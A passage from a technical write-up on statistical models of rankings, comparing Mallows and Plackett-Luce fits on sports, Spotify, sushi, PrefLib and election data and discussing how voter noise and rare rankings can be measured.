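They measured the dispersion of each profile using how often each alternative occupies each position. The measure is 0 if all the rankings are identical and 1 if they are as varied as possible. Ideally, they would have measured how far the rankings are from the profile's Kemeny ranking, but they used this faster substitute because a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard to find.

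In all three data sets, this measure stays roughly constant as the number of alternatives grows, which matches a Mallows model with a fixed normalised dispersion but not one with a fixed φ.

φ can be misleading when comparing rankings of different lengths. In the Spotify profiles, its estimate is about 0.6 for charts of 50 to 60 songs and about 0.8 for charts of 160. Both values correspond to a normalised dispersion of about 0.10, or 5% of pairs in the wrong order, so the higher φ does not mean the longer charts are noisier. Simulating a chart of 160 songs with φ = 0.6 would put less than 2% of pairs in the wrong order.

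The football result is the most convincing of the three. The extra teams come from a weaker division and should mostly join at the bottom of the ranking, so a fixed φ ought to work well, but the level of disagreement still doesn't fall. The Spotify result is weaker evidence because fewer songs last through a volatile month, so the number of songs depends on the noise.

Boehmer and colleagues note that each data set has something like a true underlying order, such as the strength of the teams or the popularity of the songs. Voters in a political election may instead want opposite things.

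### How common are large disagreements?

*Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* tests the choice of distance. It replaces the Kendall tau distance with one based on how many places each item moves, so that

P(r) is proportional to exp(−β × the sum of (places moved)^α).

The exponent α, β and the central ranking are all estimated from the data. For ten leading college teams, the estimates are α = 1.096 and β = 0.178 in basketball, and α = 0.442 and β = 0.455 in football. Moving a team nine places therefore counts 11 times as much as moving it one place in basketball, but only 2.6 times as much in football.

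The effect on unusual rankings is very large. The table shows how likely a changed ranking is, relative to the central one, under the two fitted models and under Kendall tau models that treat swaps of neighbours about the same way:

| Change to the central ranking | Basketball fit | Kendall tau, φ = 0.7 | Football fit | Kendall tau, φ = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two neighbours swap | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
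| First and last swap | 1/52 | 1/430 | 1/11 | 1 in 6 million |
| Complete reversal | 1/39,000 | 1 in 9 million | 1/6,600 | 1 in 8 × 10^17 |

Two models can assign similar probabilities to small changes in a ranking and still differ by a factor of 10^14 in the probability they assign to a reversal. A minimum probability calculated from a fitted φ depends heavily on the assumption that Kendall tau is the right distance.

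The paper's data are media rankings, not match results, so a long move means an outlet placed a team far from its position in the central ranking. The paper nevertheless interprets a low exponent as a sign of frequent upsets, in which a low-ranked team beats a top one. The football rankings also span three seasons, so some long moves may reflect real changes in a team's strength.

The exponent for a sport also changes with the number of teams ranked. With 100 teams it drops to 0.002 in basketball and 0.003 in football. At exponents this small, a team that is out of place counts almost the same however far it has moved.

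Separate fits for the two sports give almost the same value, which makes both estimates more credible. But the calculation ignores moves of more than seven places, and the paper proves this shortcut accurate only for exponents of at least 1. For 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the exponent is 0.764 with a standard deviation of 0.378, which is too imprecise to conclude much from.

### Which model fits better?

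Two papers fitted Mallows and Plackett-Luce to the same sushi rankings and got opposite results about which model did better. *Learning Rich Rankings* (Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander, 2023) reports an average log-probability on held-out rankings of −14.24 for Plackett-Luce and −22.23 for Mallows, where higher is better. In *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, Mallows with the ordinary Kendall tau distance predicts 51.1% of pairs correctly, and Plackett-Luce predicts 48.2%.

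Both comparisons understate how well the losing model can fit. The uniform distribution over rankings of ten alternatives gives each ranking a log-probability of −15.10. The fitted Mallows model did worse than this, even though Mallows with φ = 1 is the uniform distribution. Seshadri and colleagues chose the central ranking by a greedy approximation, and they acknowledge that Mallows performs poorly "at least fit this way".

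In the other paper, Plackett-Luce does worse than a coin toss on the sushi rankings. A problem with the fitting or scoring seems a more likely cause than overfitting, which the paper suggests as the reason for a similar result in basketball. A model with nine free parameters can hardly overfit 4,000 sushi rankings. The Plackett-Luce fit by Seshadri and colleagues gives held-out sushi rankings about 2.4 times their probability under the uniform distribution, so the model can learn something from these data.

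Other comparisons are also mixed. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024) cites an earlier study that preferred Mallows for a set of potato rankings, and gets a similar result when it compares mixtures of each model on its own data. *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* (2013) finds Plackett-Luce more flexible on the sushi data because it can space alternatives unevenly. Plackett-Luce's predictions still differ noticeably from the observed pairwise frequencies, and a model with normally distributed noise does better.

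For elections, the main problem with both models is that one central ranking or one set of weights cannot describe supporters of several parties. Seshadri and colleagues also fitted a model in which an alternative's chance of being picked next depends on which others remain. On ballots from three Irish elections, it gives held-out ballots between 1.6 and 2.5 times the probability that Plackett-Luce does. Most of the improvement is near the top of the ballot, though not in the first choice. They attribute this to many voters ranking one party's candidates and then stopping.

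This is less of a problem for smoothed analysis, where the adversary can give each voter a different central ranking. Smoothed analysis can therefore model an electorate with several parties even if no single Mallows or Plackett-Luce distribution describes it.

### Ties in PrefLib

Xia counted ties for first place in 307 profiles of complete rankings from PrefLib:

| Rule | Profiles with a tie |
| --- | --- |
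| Borda | 1.6% |
| Copeland | 2.6% |
| Plurality | 4.6% |
| Minimax, Schulze and ranked pairs | 6.8% each |
| Single transferable vote | 7.5% |
| Coombs, which repeatedly removes the alternative with the most last places | 10.4% |
| Veto | 31.3% |

The figure for veto is high mainly because some profiles have more alternatives than voters.

Copeland ties stay common in large electorates under impartial culture, but Copeland produces fewer ties in PrefLib data than any rule except Borda. A Condorcet winner always wins alone under Copeland, so most of the PrefLib profiles probably have a Condorcet winner, and majority cycles are probably rarer in them than under impartial culture.

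These figures don't measure how noisy the voters are, because an election with a wide margin has no tie even if every voter has φ = 0, and a small committee can easily tie when φ is large. Xia warns against drawing conclusions about presidential elections, since some profiles in this part of PrefLib do not come from elections.

### Asking the same voter twice

Fitting a single model to a whole electorate cannot separate noise from real disagreement. Suppose half the voters always report 1, 2, 3 and the other half always report 3, 2, 1. The best-fitting Mallows model has φ = 1, because the voters split evenly on every pair, but each voter has φ = 0. A high fitted φ is therefore no evidence for the lower bound that the theorems assume.

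Repeated rankings by the same voter would help. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) has data of this kind, although the voter is a language model. The model ranked five other models' answers to each of 3,000 questions five times, giving 15,000 rankings. The paper reports a Mallows parameter of 0.219. This must be λ, because φ = 0.219 would put neighbours in the right order 82% of the time, and the top two models are in the right order only 57.6% of the time. The corresponding φ is about 0.80.

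The estimate of φ was 0.80 mostly because we counted differences between questions as noise. When the judge ranked answers to the same question again, it reversed an average of only about 1.1 of the ten pairs. If the repeats are Mallows draws around a separate central ranking for each question, φ is about 0.15.

Human voters may behave differently. The research that Flanigan and colleagues cite on small shocks does not measure how often such shocks reverse a person's whole ranking. Their claim that this is rare is plausible, since reversing a ranking of ten alternatives means changing one's mind about all 45 pairs. The frequency of such reversals still matters for any theorem that depends on ε.

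If a study asked people twice, those who remembered their first answer might repeat it, which would make them look less noisy than they are. If the researchers waited long enough for people to forget, some would have changed their minds for good reasons.

### Rankings that nobody has cast

Even a very large study could not show that a ranking is impossible. The 5,000 sushi rankings can include at most 0.14% of the 3,628,800 possible ones, so nearly all rankings would be missing from the data even if every ranking were equally likely. If a particular ranking never appears in 5,000 independent draws, we can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about 0.06%. That limit is more than 2,000 times the ranking's probability under the uniform distribution.

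Confirming that a rare ranking is possible is almost as hard. With five alternatives and φ = 0.5, a reversal has probability 1/9,765, and it would take about 29,000 votes to have a 95% chance of seeing one. With ten alternatives, the probability is about 1 in 10^16, and no study could be large enough. Any estimate of ε at that scale comes from the model's formula, and the basketball and football fits show how much it depends on the choice of formula.

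In an election of realistic size, it hardly matters whether a reversed ranking is possible. With φ = 0.5 and ten alternatives, a million voters would cast about 10^−10 reversed ballots on average. Setting the probability of a reversed ballot to zero would violate strict positivity, but it would almost certainly not change the result.

The noise that breaks ties under plurality is much easier to measure. If 1,000 people ranked the same alternatives twice, we could estimate the share who change their first choice to within about three percentage points. For veto, the same study could count how many people change the alternative they rank last.
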